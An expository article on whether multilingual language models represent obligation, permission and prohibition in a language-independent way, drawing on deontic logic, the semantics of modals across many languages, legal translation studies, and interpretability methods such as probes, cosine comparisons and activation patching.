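# Language-independent representations of obligation and permission in language models

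## Deontic concepts and how a language model stores concepts

Deontic concepts are concepts of what a norm requires, allows or forbids. The main ones are obligation (or duty), permission, prohibition and the claim-right, which is a right held against someone who owes the matching duty. The norm can be a statute, a moral principle or a hospital's visiting rules. Multilingual language models are programs that learn from text in many languages to predict how a text continues. They handle deontic concepts in every language they have learned well, but how they do so internally is much less settled.

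A car park notice that reads "You must pay" in English can be the single word *ödemelisiniz* in Turkish, where the suffix *-meli* expresses necessity. In Chinese it might read *nǐ bìxū fùqián*, where the separate word *bìxū* expresses it. The three versions have no word in common, yet a competent model will translate each into the others and will answer correctly, in all three languages, that a driver who leaves without paying has broken a rule. The model may do this by converting all three notices into a common internal form that marks an obligation on the reader, and working from that. Or it may have learned English obligation from English text and Turkish obligation from Turkish text, with links between the two that are good enough for translation. Both arrangements would produce the same behaviour in easy cases, but they should differ in harder ones. If developers teach the model a correction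 in English, it ought to carry over to Turkish under the first arrangement, but there is no particular reason to expect this under the second.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies what follows from statements about norms, writes O for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permissible that" and F for "it is forbidden that". With p for any state of affairs, it usually takes O as basic and defines the other two:

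Fp = O(not p)

Pp = not O(not p)

The first line makes "Smoking is forbidden on the ward" equivalent to "It is obligatory not to smoke on the ward". The second makes "You may park here overnight" equivalent to "You have no obligation not to park here overnight". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this scheme, or minor variants of it, back to Ockham and Leibniz, and treats the choice of O as a convention. One could equally start with P and define Op as not P(not p). A model therefore does not need a separate representation for each of the three concepts. One of them plus a general-purpose negation would be enough, and the logic does not determine which one a model would use.

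The position of the negation also changes the meaning. O(not p) means that p is forbidden, while not O(p) means only that p is not required. *Modality and Language*, an encyclopedia article on words such as "must" and "may", points out that English *must not* has the first meaning, while its word-for-word German counterpart, *muss nicht*, has the second. A system that only matched words would therefore translate a German exemption as an English prohibition.

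The traditional scheme also assumes that obligations never conflict, so Op and O(not p) cannot both hold. Under that assumption, everything is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional. However, Kaufmann (2026), in *Priority modality*, a survey of how languages express rules, goals and desires, notes that some sentences reporting conflicting obligations seem true, as when someone has promised to be in two places at once.

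The definition of P is narrower than the everyday idea of permission because it covers only weak permission, which is the absence of a contrary obligation. Strong permission requires that a rule or a person has explicitly allowed the act. Flying a kite is weakly permitted in a park with no rule about kites, and strongly permitted if a sign says kites are welcome. English sometimes marks the difference. Kaufmann, drawing on the linguist Friederike Moltmann, observes that "Mary is permitted to take a walk" fits both kinds, whereas "Mary has permission to take a walk" fits only the strong kind. Because weak permission is only an absence, it is not obvious that a model would represent it at all.

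Obligation is in many respects like necessity. On the usual analysis, p is obligatory (Op) when it holds in every possible world that is acceptable under the norm, and permitted (Pp) when it holds in at least one of them. Unlike what is necessary, though, what is obligatory often fails to happen, because people break rules. Violations also cause a problem for the analysis. Suppose that a city's bylaws ban double parking and fine offenders, and that Robin has double-parked. "Robin must pay a fine" is true, but in worlds where everybody obeys the bylaws, nobody double-parks and so nobody pays a fine. The linguist Angelika Kratzer's solution, now standard in her field, is to hold the relevant facts fixed, including Robin's offence, and rank the remaining worlds by how well they meet the bylaws. Something is obligatory if it holds in the best of those worlds. A reader of "you must pay" therefore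 has to work out which facts and which norm are meant, usually from context.

A law can also prohibit something without using the vocabulary of prohibition. Kaufmann discusses a Massachusetts provision that fined anyone who sold a cigarette to a person under eighteen. Taken alone, the provision banned these sales only by punishing them, though the current statute adds an explicit ban. Words are still a useful guide in practice. *An Automated Framework for the Extraction of Semantic Legal Metadata* (Sleimi, Sannier and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for labelling clauses in Luxembourg's legislation, and classes a "shall" that comes with a sanction as a penalty statement and a "may" as a permission. A model that had learned only this sort of cue would appear to have the concept as long as the cues were reliable.

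### Claim-rights and privileges

The English word *right* refers to several different relations. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld thought this endangered clear legal reasoning and proposed defining a right strictly in terms of duty. In *Hohfeld on Rights*, Hohfeld (1919) wrote that if X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty toward X to stay off, and that the two statements are equivalent. He suggested calling this relation a "claim". *Rights*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general form that A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. For example, an employee's right to wages is a claim because the employer has a duty to the employee to pay them.

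A privilege is only the absence of a duty. Someone who finds a shell on the beach has a right to pick it up in the sense that they have no duty to leave it there, and this alone puts nobody else under a duty. Hohfeld's example is a shrimp salad whose owners tell X he may eat it if he can, but don't agree to stay out of his way. X has a privilege of eating the salad but no claim against interference. He violates no right of the owners by eating it, and an owner who holds the dish so tightly that X gets nothing violates no right of his.

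In logical terms, a claim-right adds to the obligation operator O the agent to whom the duty is owed. "The driver must pay" does not specify this agent. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, write an obligation with two subscripts, one for the agent who has the duty and one for the agent to whom it is owed. They treat privilege as the matching weak permission, which means that the first agent has no duty toward the second to do the opposite. Boer and Sileno (2026), in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, compare a claim and its duty to two pieces on a game board that always move together, since both describe the same relation from different sides.

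If a model's representations followed this logic, "The employer owes Ana her wages" and "Ana has a claim to her wages" would produce closely related internal states despite their different subjects and verbs. Whether they do is an empirical question. A researcher who collected sentences containing *right* would get a mix of claims and privileges, and German *Recht* or French *droit* would add a further meaning, law in general.

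### Other uses of "must"

"You must pay" states an obligation, while "You must be tired" draws a conclusion from evidence. Linguists call the first use deontic and the second epistemic, and describe them as flavours of the same word. *Have to* has both flavours. "Visitors have to leave by six" can be a hospital rule, and "It has to be raining" can be a conclusion drawn from seeing people come in with wet umbrellas. Another flavour concerns goals. "You have to take the subway" normally names a means to a goal, and a person who walks instead breaks no rule. Kaufmann concedes that this use is hard to separate from the deontic one when the goal is to stay within the rules. An internal state that responded to every *must* would represent necessity in general, or perhaps only the word, and so would reveal little about how a model represents obligation.

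Even a clearly deontic sentence can be used in different ways. A parent who tells a child "You may take an apple" is usually giving permission, whereas a sibling who passes the message on is reporting that permission. A speaker can also state a norm without accepting it. "The law forbids it" reports a norm and "It is wrong" endorses one, but the grammar of *must* and *should* does not show which the speaker intends. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a meat-eater at a dinner party who warns a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat. The meat-eater sees no reason against eating it and is only telling the friend what vegetarianism requires. Raz called such statements detached, as opposed to committed.

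Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes reporting a norm from endorsing it. McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, attributes the difference to what the sentence means on the occasion. The detached warning amounts to "You ought, if you intend to act as vegetarianism requires, not to eat this dish", with the "ought" governing the whole conditional. The friend could satisfy it either by giving up vegetarianism or by leaving the dish alone, so merely intending to be a vegetarian creates no duty. Mullins (2018), in *Detachment and Deontic Language in Law*, attributes the difference to what the statement suggests in conversation. A deontic statement ordinarily suggests that the rules reflect the speaker's own commitments, but the speaker can explicitly cancel that suggestion or let the context cancel it. On Mullins's view, a report and an endorsement have a common core that a single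 representation could serve, whereas on McBride's they express different propositions.

On either view, an internal representation of "wrong" is not the same as one of "forbidden by this rule". People consider many lawful acts wrong and many parking offences morally acceptable. Much of the research on language models concerns moral judgement and harm, which involve endorsing a norm, so it bears only indirectly on duties under a rule. The distinction applies to the sentences a model processes or produces and implies nothing about whether the model has commitments of its own.

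### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Must* is usually one token, while *ödemelisiniz* is usually several. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises a token's list using the tokens before it, so the list for *pay*, which at first reflects little more than the word itself, can later reflect that the payment is compulsory. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. The model uses the hidden state at the last layer to compute how likely each possible next token is.

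A hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers commonly assume that many concepts correspond to directions in this space, and that a concept is more strongly present the further a hidden state lies along its direction. They can look for an obligation direction by averaging the hidden states from sentences that impose a duty, averaging those from matched sentences that do not, and subtracting the second average from the first.

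A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept in a model's hidden states. The simplest kind measures how far a hidden state lies along one direction and compares the result with a threshold. In steering, researchers add a direction to the hidden states while the model runs and check whether the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to split each hidden state into a few components drawn from a very large set. Researchers interpret these components, called features, by looking at the texts that activate them. A feature that activated on tax demands, visiting rules and speed limits might represent obligation. Researchers don't have to choose concepts in advance to train a sparse autoencoder, whereas a probe learns to detect whatever its labels mark.

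Probes that seem to measure the same thing can give different results. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared methods for estimating which language a multilingual model works in internally while it answers questions. One kind of probe decodes a language from the hidden state, and another measures how closely that state resembles those typical of each language. The two gave different results for the same models. By the resemblance measure, Llama-2 (2023) drew on a mixture of English and other languages, while Apertus-8B (2025) drew almost entirely on languages other than English. The paper interprets the disagreement as evidence that the probes capture different aspects of processing. It studied language identity rather than deontic concepts, but probes for duty may also differ in what they capture.

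### What "shared" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model could have a shared representation of obligation if a probe can detect the concept in each language. For example, a probe trained on English sentences and another trained on Turkish sentences both succeed. The information is then present in both languages, but possibly in unrelated forms, because the two probes may rely on orthogonal directions.

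A stronger claim is that the concept can be read from the same direction in all the languages. Probe transfer tests this by training a probe on English, for example, and applying it unchanged to Turkish. If one probe works in all the languages, the weaker claim also holds, but the case of the two unrelated directions shows that the reverse is not true. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes for grammatical correctness on English in Llama and Gemma models, then applied them without further training to Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. The probes transferred to a useful degree and generally judged grammaticality better than the probability the model assigned to the sentence. They did much worse than that probability on sentences that differed in plausibility, which suggests that they tracked grammar and not just any kind of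 oddness. This result offers a method for studying duty and permission but no evidence about how models represent them. No published study appears to have trained probes for these concepts in several languages and tested the transfer. Such a study would need controls to show that the probes were not detecting legal vocabulary or moral disapproval instead.

The strongest claim is that the model uses that direction in every language. A probe alone can't establish this, because it may detect a pattern in the hidden states that no later layer uses. To test for use, a researcher could subtract the direction found in English while the model processes the Turkish notice, then ask in Turkish whether a driver who left without paying broke a rule. If the answer changes from yes to no while answers about the price and the opening hours stay the same, the direction affects the model's output in Turkish.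 This is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on the direction, because a large enough change can produce hidden states that no ordinary text would produce.

The answer may also vary by concept and by language pair. A model could use the same direction for prohibition in English, Dutch and Turkish, but have no comparable direction for claim-rights in any of them.

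## How languages express obligation and permission

A language-independent representation of obligation would have to ignore differences in how languages express it, which go well beyond vocabulary. English uses *must* both for duties and for conclusions from evidence, while many other languages express the two differently. A few languages have no separate words for obligation and permission.

### One meaning for each modal

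The sentence "John may watch TV" can mean that somebody allows John to watch TV or that, for all the speaker knows, John watches TV. *Modality* (2011), a handbook article, sets out Kratzer's argument that both readings use a single neutral *may*, and that an added phrase or, if there is none, the context supplies the rest of the meaning. In "In view of his father's orders, John may watch TV", the opening phrase is not redundant, so *may* cannot already contain the father's orders. Permissions also differ, since the rules could be those of John's mother, a dormitory or a prison, and without a neutral *may* English would need a separate one for each.

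The missing part is what Kratzer calls a conversational background, a function that assigns a set of propositions to each possible world, such as everything John's father has ordered in that world. Modals use two of them, one for each step in the double-parking example: the modal base, f, gives the facts to hold fixed, and the ordering source, g, gives the ideal for ranking the worlds that remain. If Best(f, g, w) stands for the worlds that fit the facts at w and come closest to the ideal, then in simplified form:

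"must p" is true at w if and only if p holds in every world in Best(f, g, w)

"may p" is true at w if and only if p holds in at least one world in Best(f, g, w)

The choice between "every" and "at least one" determines the modal's force, and f and g determine its flavour. In a deontic sentence, f gives the circumstances and g gives the norms. According to *Modality and Language*, f gives the evidence in an epistemic sentence, and g either ranks worlds by plausibility or plays no part.

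On this account, obligation is necessity relative to a body of norms. A model could therefore represent it in two parts, with one direction for the necessity shared by "You must be tired" and "You must pay", and another that distinguishes norms from evidence. A researcher who looked for a single obligation direction might then find a mixture of the two.

### Modals that cover both duty and inference

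Kratzer's case also rests on comparison between languages. Modals in other languages have several flavours, as *must* and *may* do. French *devoir*, Malay *mesti* and Cairene Arabic *laazim* can each express both duties and inferences. According to *Modality*, this pattern is highly unlikely to have arisen by accident in so many languages.

The pattern appears at least partly in about half of the languages surveyed in the *World Atlas of Language Structures*. There, van der Auwera and Ammann compare epistemic modality with what they call situational modality, which includes ability and opportunity as well as obligation and permission. Of the 207 languages, 36 have markers that can express both kinds of modality, for possibility as well as for necessity. Another 66 have such markers for only possibility or only necessity, and 105 have none.

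West Greenlandic uses the suffix *-ssa* both for obligation, as in "You must go to bed early", and for inference, as in "She must be in Copenhagen". Hungarian has this overlap only for possibility. Speakers use *lehet* both to ask whether they are allowed to go home and to say that they might be coming. Evenki, a language of Siberia, uses one set of suffixes for what someone can or must do and a different set for what is probably the case.

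Nearly all European languages have high overlap, but van der Auwera and Ammann found no examples in sub-Saharan Africa or the Americas. This limits what a comparison of European languages can show about a model. If researchers found the same "obligation" direction in English, French and German, it might represent every kind of necessity, and they could not detect the mistake by comparing those three languages.

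Some languages have modals that express only deontic meanings. Matthewson (2024) lists *anook* in Gitksan, a language of British Columbia, as a modal of permission. The list has no modal only for obligation, though it includes *sgi*, which expresses a weaker necessity arising from circumstances in general. Deontic logic can start from either obligation or permission, but such an asymmetry in a language's vocabulary may make one easier to learn.

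### Modals that leave the force open

In St'át'imcets, a Salish language spoken in British Columbia, the modal word fixes the flavour (deontic or epistemic) and context determines the force (necessity or possibility), roughly the reverse of English. *Cross-linguistic variation in modality systems* (Matthewson 2010), which builds on work with Hotze Rullmann and Henry Davis, gives a sentence with the deontic modal *ka* that can mean "You must see your husband now" or "You may see your husband now". It cannot express a guess about whether the meeting is taking place. Another modal, *k'a*, is always epistemic, and a sentence with it can mean that Philomena is certainly in her house or that she is possibly there.

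Rullmann, Matthewson and Davis (2008) analysed these modals as words of necessity whose domain can shrink. A claim about every world in some smaller group of acceptable worlds is weaker than a claim about all acceptable worlds, because it guarantees only that some of them are as described. If the group has just one member, "every" and "at least one" are equivalent.

Nez Perce, a language of the Columbia River plateau, has a modal suffix *-o'qa* that looks similar. A speaker handing over two blankets for a camping trip can use it in a sentence that translates equally well as "You can take these" and "You should take these". But *Modals without scales* (Deal 2011) argues that *-o'qa* always means possibility. When an English speaker says "You may take two blankets", the listener usually infers that taking them is not compulsory, since otherwise the speaker would have said *must*. Nez Perce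 has no stronger word to use instead, so the listener has no reason to draw that inference. Speakers can therefore use *-o'qa* even when the act is required, because whatever is required is also possible under the rules.

If the argument is right, *-o'qa* should mean only possibility in if-clauses. "If you must go in" is not a stronger version of "if you may go in", so the explanation for the suffix's apparent flexibility doesn't apply there. The judgments of Deal's four consultants matched this prediction. They accepted the suffix for "the doctor needs to see him right away" as the second half of a conditional, but in the if-clause the same words meant only "if the doctor can see him". They also tended to prefer translations with *can*. When Deal asked about a sentence on a woman's rule that dogs stay outside, one consultant objected that "there was no mention of any kind of rule there".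 St'át'imcets speakers have the opposite preference in translation, which fits the necessity analysis, although grammatical restrictions have made the if-clause test hard to run in that language.

The modal *anga* in Kinande, a Bantu language, falls between these extremes. Newkirk (2022) describes it as a modal that can express possibility or the weaker necessity of *should*, but never the strong necessity of *must*.

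A model's hidden state for a modal such as *-o'qa* or *ka* might therefore carry no information about whether the act is required until the model has combined the modal with the surrounding text.

Despite all this variety, some combinations of meanings seem not to occur. Steinert-Threlkeld, Imel and Guo (2023), in *A semantic universal for modality*, treat the meaning of a modal m as the set of force and flavour pairs it can express, and propose that

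meaning(m) = forces(m) × flavours(m)

A modal can express every combination of its forces and flavours. English *must* has one force and several flavours, and St'át'imcets *ka* has two forces and one flavour. Washo, a language of the western United States, has a modal that covers both forces in several flavours. All three fit this pattern, but an imaginary word *mighst* that meant only "it is possible, given the evidence" and "it is required, given the rules" would not, because it would lack the other two combinations.

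Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues know of no counterexample, but the result depends partly on how one counts words. German *soll* and *sollte* would break the rule if they were forms of one modal, but they count them as two because the additional ending in *sollte* makes its own contribution to the meaning. The data are also still sparse. *Cross-linguistic dataset of force-flavor combinations in modal elements*, which researchers built with a questionnaire to make such proposals testable, covers 24 languages. One explanation Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues suggest for the universal is that modals of this kind are easier to learn. If so, a neural network might also learn more easily to keep force and flavour apart. This is a reasonable guess about models, but the linguistic data don't establish it.

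### Verb endings, adverbs and whole clauses

Some languages can mark permission with an affix on the verb instead of a separate word. In *Situational Possibility*, a second atlas chapter, van der Auwera and Ammann find that 63 of 234 languages can express permission, ability and similar possibilities this way. Another 158 lack such affixes but have verbal constructions like English *may* or French *pouvoir*, and 13 use only other means.

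Many of these markers also have meanings outside modality. In Daga, spoken in Papua New Guinea, one verb form means both "We will get it" and "We can get it". Slovene speakers give permission with an adverb, *lahkó*, that literally means "easily". Korean speakers can say "You may go" with a sentence that literally means "Even if you go, it is good". None of its words means permission, so the listener has to combine the concession ("even if you go") with the favourable judgement ("it is good"), which comes at the end.

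Matulewska, Oh and Zozula (2017), in *Exponents of Deontic Modality in Korean, Indonesian, English and Polish*, found that the Korean Civil Code sometimes imposes an obligation with a verb form meaning "must do" and sometimes with a noun, in a phrase that amounts to "a duty to do it exists". The plain present tense can also impose one. In an English sentence, a language model can detect a permission or duty before the main verb, but in Korean it may not be able to until the last word.

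### Negation

Languages differ in which modal they negate and in whether the negation applies to the modal or to the act, as in the earlier contrast between English *must not* and German *muss nicht*.

| Sentence | Modal and its force | Logical form | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: *You must not go* | *must*, necessity | O(not p) | forbids going |
| French: *Tu ne dois pas partir* | *devoir*, necessity | O(not p) | forbids leaving |
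| German: *Du musst nicht gehen* | *müssen*, necessity | not O(p) | lifts a duty to go |
| German: *Du darfst nicht gehen* | *dürfen*, possibility | not P(p) | forbids going |
| English: *You don't have to go* | *have to*, necessity | not O(p) | lifts a duty to go |
| Nez Perce: *wéet'u 'ee kiyó'qa* | *-o'qa*, possibility | not P(p) | forbids going |

In French, *ne dois pas* usually expresses a prohibition, whereas German *musst nicht* means that there is no obligation. German speakers normally forbid something by negating the verb for permission, as in *darfst nicht*. Under the traditional definitions, "not permitted to go" is equivalent to "obliged not to go". This is why *darfst nicht* and English *must not* can translate each other, although *darfst* is a modal of possibility and *must* is a modal of necessity.

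A modal's scope also depends on its flavour. *Modality* observes that epistemic modals tend to take scope over the rest of the sentence, while other modals tend to take narrow scope. "May not" therefore has different logical structures in "You may not leave", which means that permission is refused (not P(p)), and "She may not be home", which means that she might be out. According to a summary of the survey *Modal Force and its Realization across Languages*, Swedish *får* can express either possibility or necessity in a plain sentence, but only possibility in a clause with a negation, where the combination amounts to a prohibition.

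The Nez Perce sentence in the table can only mean that the listener can't go. Deal asked how to tell someone that they don't have to leave when they wrongly believe they do, and the consultant rejected this sentence as "a different conversation". A possibility modal could in principle express the intended meaning, since "You don't have to go" is equivalent to "It is permissible for you not to go". But the modal would have to take scope over negation, and in Nez Perce negation always takes scope over the verb and its suffix. Speakers used paraphrases instead. One said "They are not making you go; you will stay here", and another offered "They won't wait" for "They don't have to wait". Both get the message across in context, but the first changes the claim to one about coercion and the second to one about the future.

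If a model has a shared representation of prohibition, *must not*, *ne dois pas* and *darfst nicht* should produce similar internal states, and German *musst nicht* should resemble its English equivalent, *don't have to*. A model that relied on similar word forms would instead group *musst nicht* with *must not*. Negated sentences therefore test for a shared representation better than sentences without negation.

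### The same norm in several legal languages

Legal translations show which forms translators accept as equivalent ways to state the same norm. Article 4 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights begins in English with "No one shall be held in slavery". The French uses the future tense, *Nul ne sera tenu en esclavage*, and the Russian uses *ne dolzhen* ("must not"). In the next clause, the English repeats *shall* ("shall be prohibited"), while the French and Russian use the present tense, *sont interdits* and *zapreshchayutsya*. In *A Contrastive Study of Deontic Modality in Parallel Texts*, Boginskaya (2021) compared the markers of permission, obligation and prohibition throughout the Declaration in these three languages and concluded that French and Russian have more in common with each other than either has with English.

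The Declaration's claim-rights are worded more consistently across the three languages. Article 3 expresses everyone's right to life with a noun in English (*has the right*), French (*a droit*) and Russian (*imeet pravo*). Typological surveys of modals contain little about such rights because they mainly cover modal verbs, affixes and particles.

Mismatches between Arabic and English have a different source. *A Corpus-Based Analysis of Deontic Modality of Obligation and Prohibition* compares Arabic constitutions and their English translations with constitutions originally drafted in English. Drafters of the Arabic texts follow no clear guidelines for modal expressions and use a wide range of them. Much of this variation reappears in the translations, although some modals in the translations match those in the constitutions drafted in English.

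Other language pairs show the same influence of the original. *Deontic Modality in English-Thai Legislative Translation* (Satthachai and Kenny, 2019) reports that Łucja Biel (2014) compared European Union law translated into Polish with laws written in Polish, and found that modal verbs of obligation were strongly overrepresented in the translations. Satthachai and Kenny used the same design for Thai. They aligned 25 treaties in English, about 173,000 words, with their Thai translations, and compared the translations with 123 Thai laws, about 1.17 million words. English and Thai words for obligation don't correspond one to one. Thai *tong* is used for *shall*, *must* and *have to*, and it can also be combined with a word for "will" in a way that English grammar doesn't permit.

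Translation can also change the force of a norm. Knežević and Brdar (2011), cited by Satthachai and Kenny, compared a Croatian plan for receiving ships in distress with its English translation. Of 113 instances of deontic modals, seven became stronger in English and two became weaker. The great majority kept their strength, though this evidence comes from a single document.

In parallel texts, translators treat a future tense, a present tense and a modal verb as ways of imposing the same duty, so languages plausibly share a concept of obligation that a model could represent. But a Polish sentence translated from English may use modals in a more English way than a Polish legislator would, so a probe could transfer well between translated sentences and less well between texts originally written in each language.

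### Universal concepts or culture-specific words

The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that every natural language appears to have words or phrases for the concepts obligatory, permissible and forbidden. He takes this as one piece of evidence that humans have an innate moral grammar, comparable to the innate grammar Noam Chomsky proposed for language.

If "words or phrases" includes paraphrases, the languages described above support Mikhail's claim. Nez Perce speakers can give permission with the suffix *-o'qa*, forbid by negating that suffix, and impose a duty with an imperative such as "Eat the meat!" They also have a noun for "rule". Deal questions a much stronger claim by the philosopher Jerrold Katz, that for any sense of a sentence in one language, every other language has a sentence with exactly that sense. Deal doubts that any Nez Perce sentence has exactly the sense of "You don't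 have to go".

How serious this gap is depends on how close a paraphrase must be. For "If I have to go in, I will", a consultant produced a sentence that literally means "If the rule says, 'Enter!', then I will enter". A defender of Katz could answer that the English sentence means exactly this when the obligation comes from a rule. Deal counts it as a simulated command, which reports what someone or something has ordered instead of stating a necessity. Matthewson's 2010 paper is closer to the universalist side. St'át'imcets modals don't specify force, but the language has verb endings that weaken it, so that "The child should sleep" becomes "I hope the child sleeps". Matthewson concludes that the modal and mood systems of different languages, taken as wholes, have very similar expressive power.

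The linguist Anna Wierzbicka thinks that languages share only a small set of simple concepts, including *good*, *bad*, *can* and *not*. She argues that much of the moral vocabulary English speakers take for granted comes from a particular history, and that *right*, *wrong* and *fair* have no exact counterparts in many languages. *Must* is not among her simple concepts, so an analysis in her terms would have to build it from others. Nez Perce speakers do something similar when they say that a sick person "can drink only water".

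Mikhail's and Wierzbicka's views are partly compatible, because a language could have a precise equivalent of *forbidden* and none of *wrong*. But they suggest different results inside a model. If Mikhail is right, text in every language distinguishes the same three statuses (obligatory, permitted and forbidden), and a model could learn them more efficiently by using one representation for all languages than by learning a separate one for each. Probes for obligation should then transfer even between languages whose modals divide up these meanings differently, and the most likely reason for any failure would be too little training text. If Wierzbicka is right, the representations shared across languages should be of simpler concepts such as possibility, negation, and good or bad. Probes trained on English moral words should then do worse in culturally distant languages, even those with plenty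 of training text.

Neither position settles whether language models represent obligation and permission in the same way across languages, because both positions are about human speakers and rest on what people say and which sentences they accept. A model might share more across languages than human speakers do, since it learns from a great deal of translated text and may treat two words as equivalent because translators habitually pair them. It might also share less, using a separate mechanism for each language that handles the same concept equally well.

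Two societies can disagree about whether adult children must support their parents and still mean the same thing by *must*. So if a model answers that question differently in English and Japanese, the difference alone is not evidence against a shared representation of obligation.

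## How a shared representation is tested

The methods for testing whether languages share a representation come from work on grammar, sentiment, figures of speech and the translation of simple words. They apply to obligation and permission with few changes.

### Finding a direction

Let h(x) be the hidden state for sentence x at a chosen layer, read at the last token. Reading at the end suits deontic concepts, because a language such as Korean may not express the duty any earlier. For a language L, the difference-of-means direction is

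d(L) = (average of h(x) over sentences that impose a duty) − (average of h(x) over matched sentences that do not)

To use d(L) as a probe, a researcher computes the dot product h(x)·d(L), which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences this way. They subtracted the average hidden state from each hidden state, then classified a sentence as grammatical if the dot product was positive.

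A logistic probe instead learns a direction w and an offset b from labelled sentences:

P(duty | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and the learned w can differ from d(L). For example, sentence length may shift hidden states along d(L) whether or not there is a duty, and w can tilt to cancel that shift. Tilting can make the probe more accurate, but it also makes w depend more on the particular sample. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) found that difference-of-means directions for sentiment were more repeatable than logistic ones in every comparison they could make.

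A probe that succeeds on new sentences in the language it was trained on supports only the weakest claim, that the concept can be detected in that language.

### Transfer between languages

The accuracy of an English probe on Turkish sentences, Acc(EN→TR), means little until one knows how well a Turkish probe does on the same sentences. A useful summary is the share of the available signal that the English probe recovers:

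R = (Acc(EN→TR) − c) / (Acc(TR→TR) − c)

Here c is the accuracy of guessing. In an invented example, half the sentences impose a duty, so c is 0.50. An English probe scores 0.92 on new English sentences, a Turkish probe scores 0.84 on new Turkish ones, and the English probe scores 0.78 on the Turkish ones. Then R = (0.78 − 0.50) / (0.84 − 0.50) = 0.28 / 0.34, or 82%. The English score is not in the formula, but it confirms that the English probe learned something that could transfer. An R of 82% would be good evidence that the concept lies along roughly the same direction in both languages.

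R is unreliable when its denominator is small. If the Turkish probe had scored 0.55, a transfer accuracy of 0.54 would still give an R of 80%, even though both accuracies could be noise. Weak probes do occur in practice. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained logistic probes for subject-verb agreement in seventeen languages on XGLM-1.7B, a model from 2021. The Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Urdu probes did no better than guessing on their own languages. A failed transfer to Turkish would therefore not have been evidence about whether English and Turkish share a representation.

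Transfer can also fail because hidden states differ between languages on average, whatever the sentences are about. This offset can push every Turkish sentence to one side of a threshold set on English. Suppose that half the sentences in each language state duties, and that English duties score +2 along the English direction and other English sentences −2, with the threshold at zero. If Turkish duties score +7 and other Turkish sentences +3, the probe will label every Turkish sentence a duty and be right half the time, even though the direction separates the Turkish sentences perfectly. Subtracting the Turkish average of 5 gives scores of +2 and −2, the same as in English.

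Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, estimate the offset from the same questions in two languages:

v(TR→EN) = average over questions q of [h(q in English) − h(q in Turkish)]

Researchers usually correct for differences between languages by subtracting each language's average from its hidden states, as *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) does for a translation model. In a study of obligation, the proportion of sentences that impose duties would have to be the same in every language. If 80% of the Turkish sentences imposed duties and only half of the English ones did, subtracting the Turkish average would remove some of the obligation signal along with the features of Turkish.

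### Comparing directions

Researchers can also compare the two directions without classifying anything. The cosine between them is

cos(d(EN), d(TR)) = d(EN)·d(TR) / (|d(EN)| × |d(TR)|)

where |d| is the length of d. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space with n dimensions have a cosine of about zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) notes. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers that is 0.016, so a cosine of only 0.10 would already be far outside what chance produces.

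A cosine above chance is only weak evidence of a shared representation, because related concepts can have similar directions too. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) estimated directions for emotions in a speech model from recordings of different speakers. The anger direction from one group of speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other group, and 0.60 with the surprise direction. The cosine between English duty and Turkish duty therefore needs to be clearly higher than the cosine between English duty and a related Turkish concept such as rudeness.

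Sampling error has the opposite effect and makes the directions look less alike than they are. Let r(EN) be the cosine between two English directions estimated from separate sets of sentences, each as large as the set behind d(EN), and define r(TR) in the same way. The standard correction is

corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(r(EN) × r(TR))

Suppose the observed cosine in the invented example is 0.60, and repeat estimates agree at 0.90 for English and 0.80 for Turkish. The corrected value is 0.60 / √(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.71. If a researcher had instead obtained 0.90 and 0.80 by splitting one set of sentences into halves, each estimate would use only half the data, so the two figures would understate the agreement between estimates from full sets. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), raises them to 0.95 and 0.89, which lowers the corrected cosine to 0.65.

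The correction assumes that the errors in the two directions are independent. Said and colleagues used the same formulas to predict how similar two directions should be, one from original sentences and the other from the same sentences translated into English and back. The prediction was too low in all fifteen comparisons. Both sets of sentences had the same content, so the errors in their directions probably pointed the same way.

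A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, so half of the squared length of the Turkish direction lies along the English one and half is orthogonal to it. Whether two directions are "the same" is therefore a matter of degree. The cosine also does not independently confirm the transfer result. If hidden states scatter equally in every direction around their averages, the invented cosines and the Turkish accuracy of 0.84 imply a transfer accuracy of about 0.77, close to the 0.78 in the example. Both measures support the claim of a common direction, but they cannot show that the model uses it.

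### Changing the hidden states

To test for use, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, turned to activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a source text S and on a target text T, and overwrites a hidden state in the second run with one from the first:

h(T, token i, layer j) ← h(S, token k, layer j)

The model then continues processing T from the altered state. For obligation, the source could be the English notice "Visitors must sign in" and the target a Turkish notice that visitors may sign in, followed by a question in Turkish about whether a visitor who didn't sign in broke a rule. If patching changes the answer from no to yes, something in the English state conveys obligation even when the model processes Turkish. If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model can still use the unaltered states of the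 other Turkish words.

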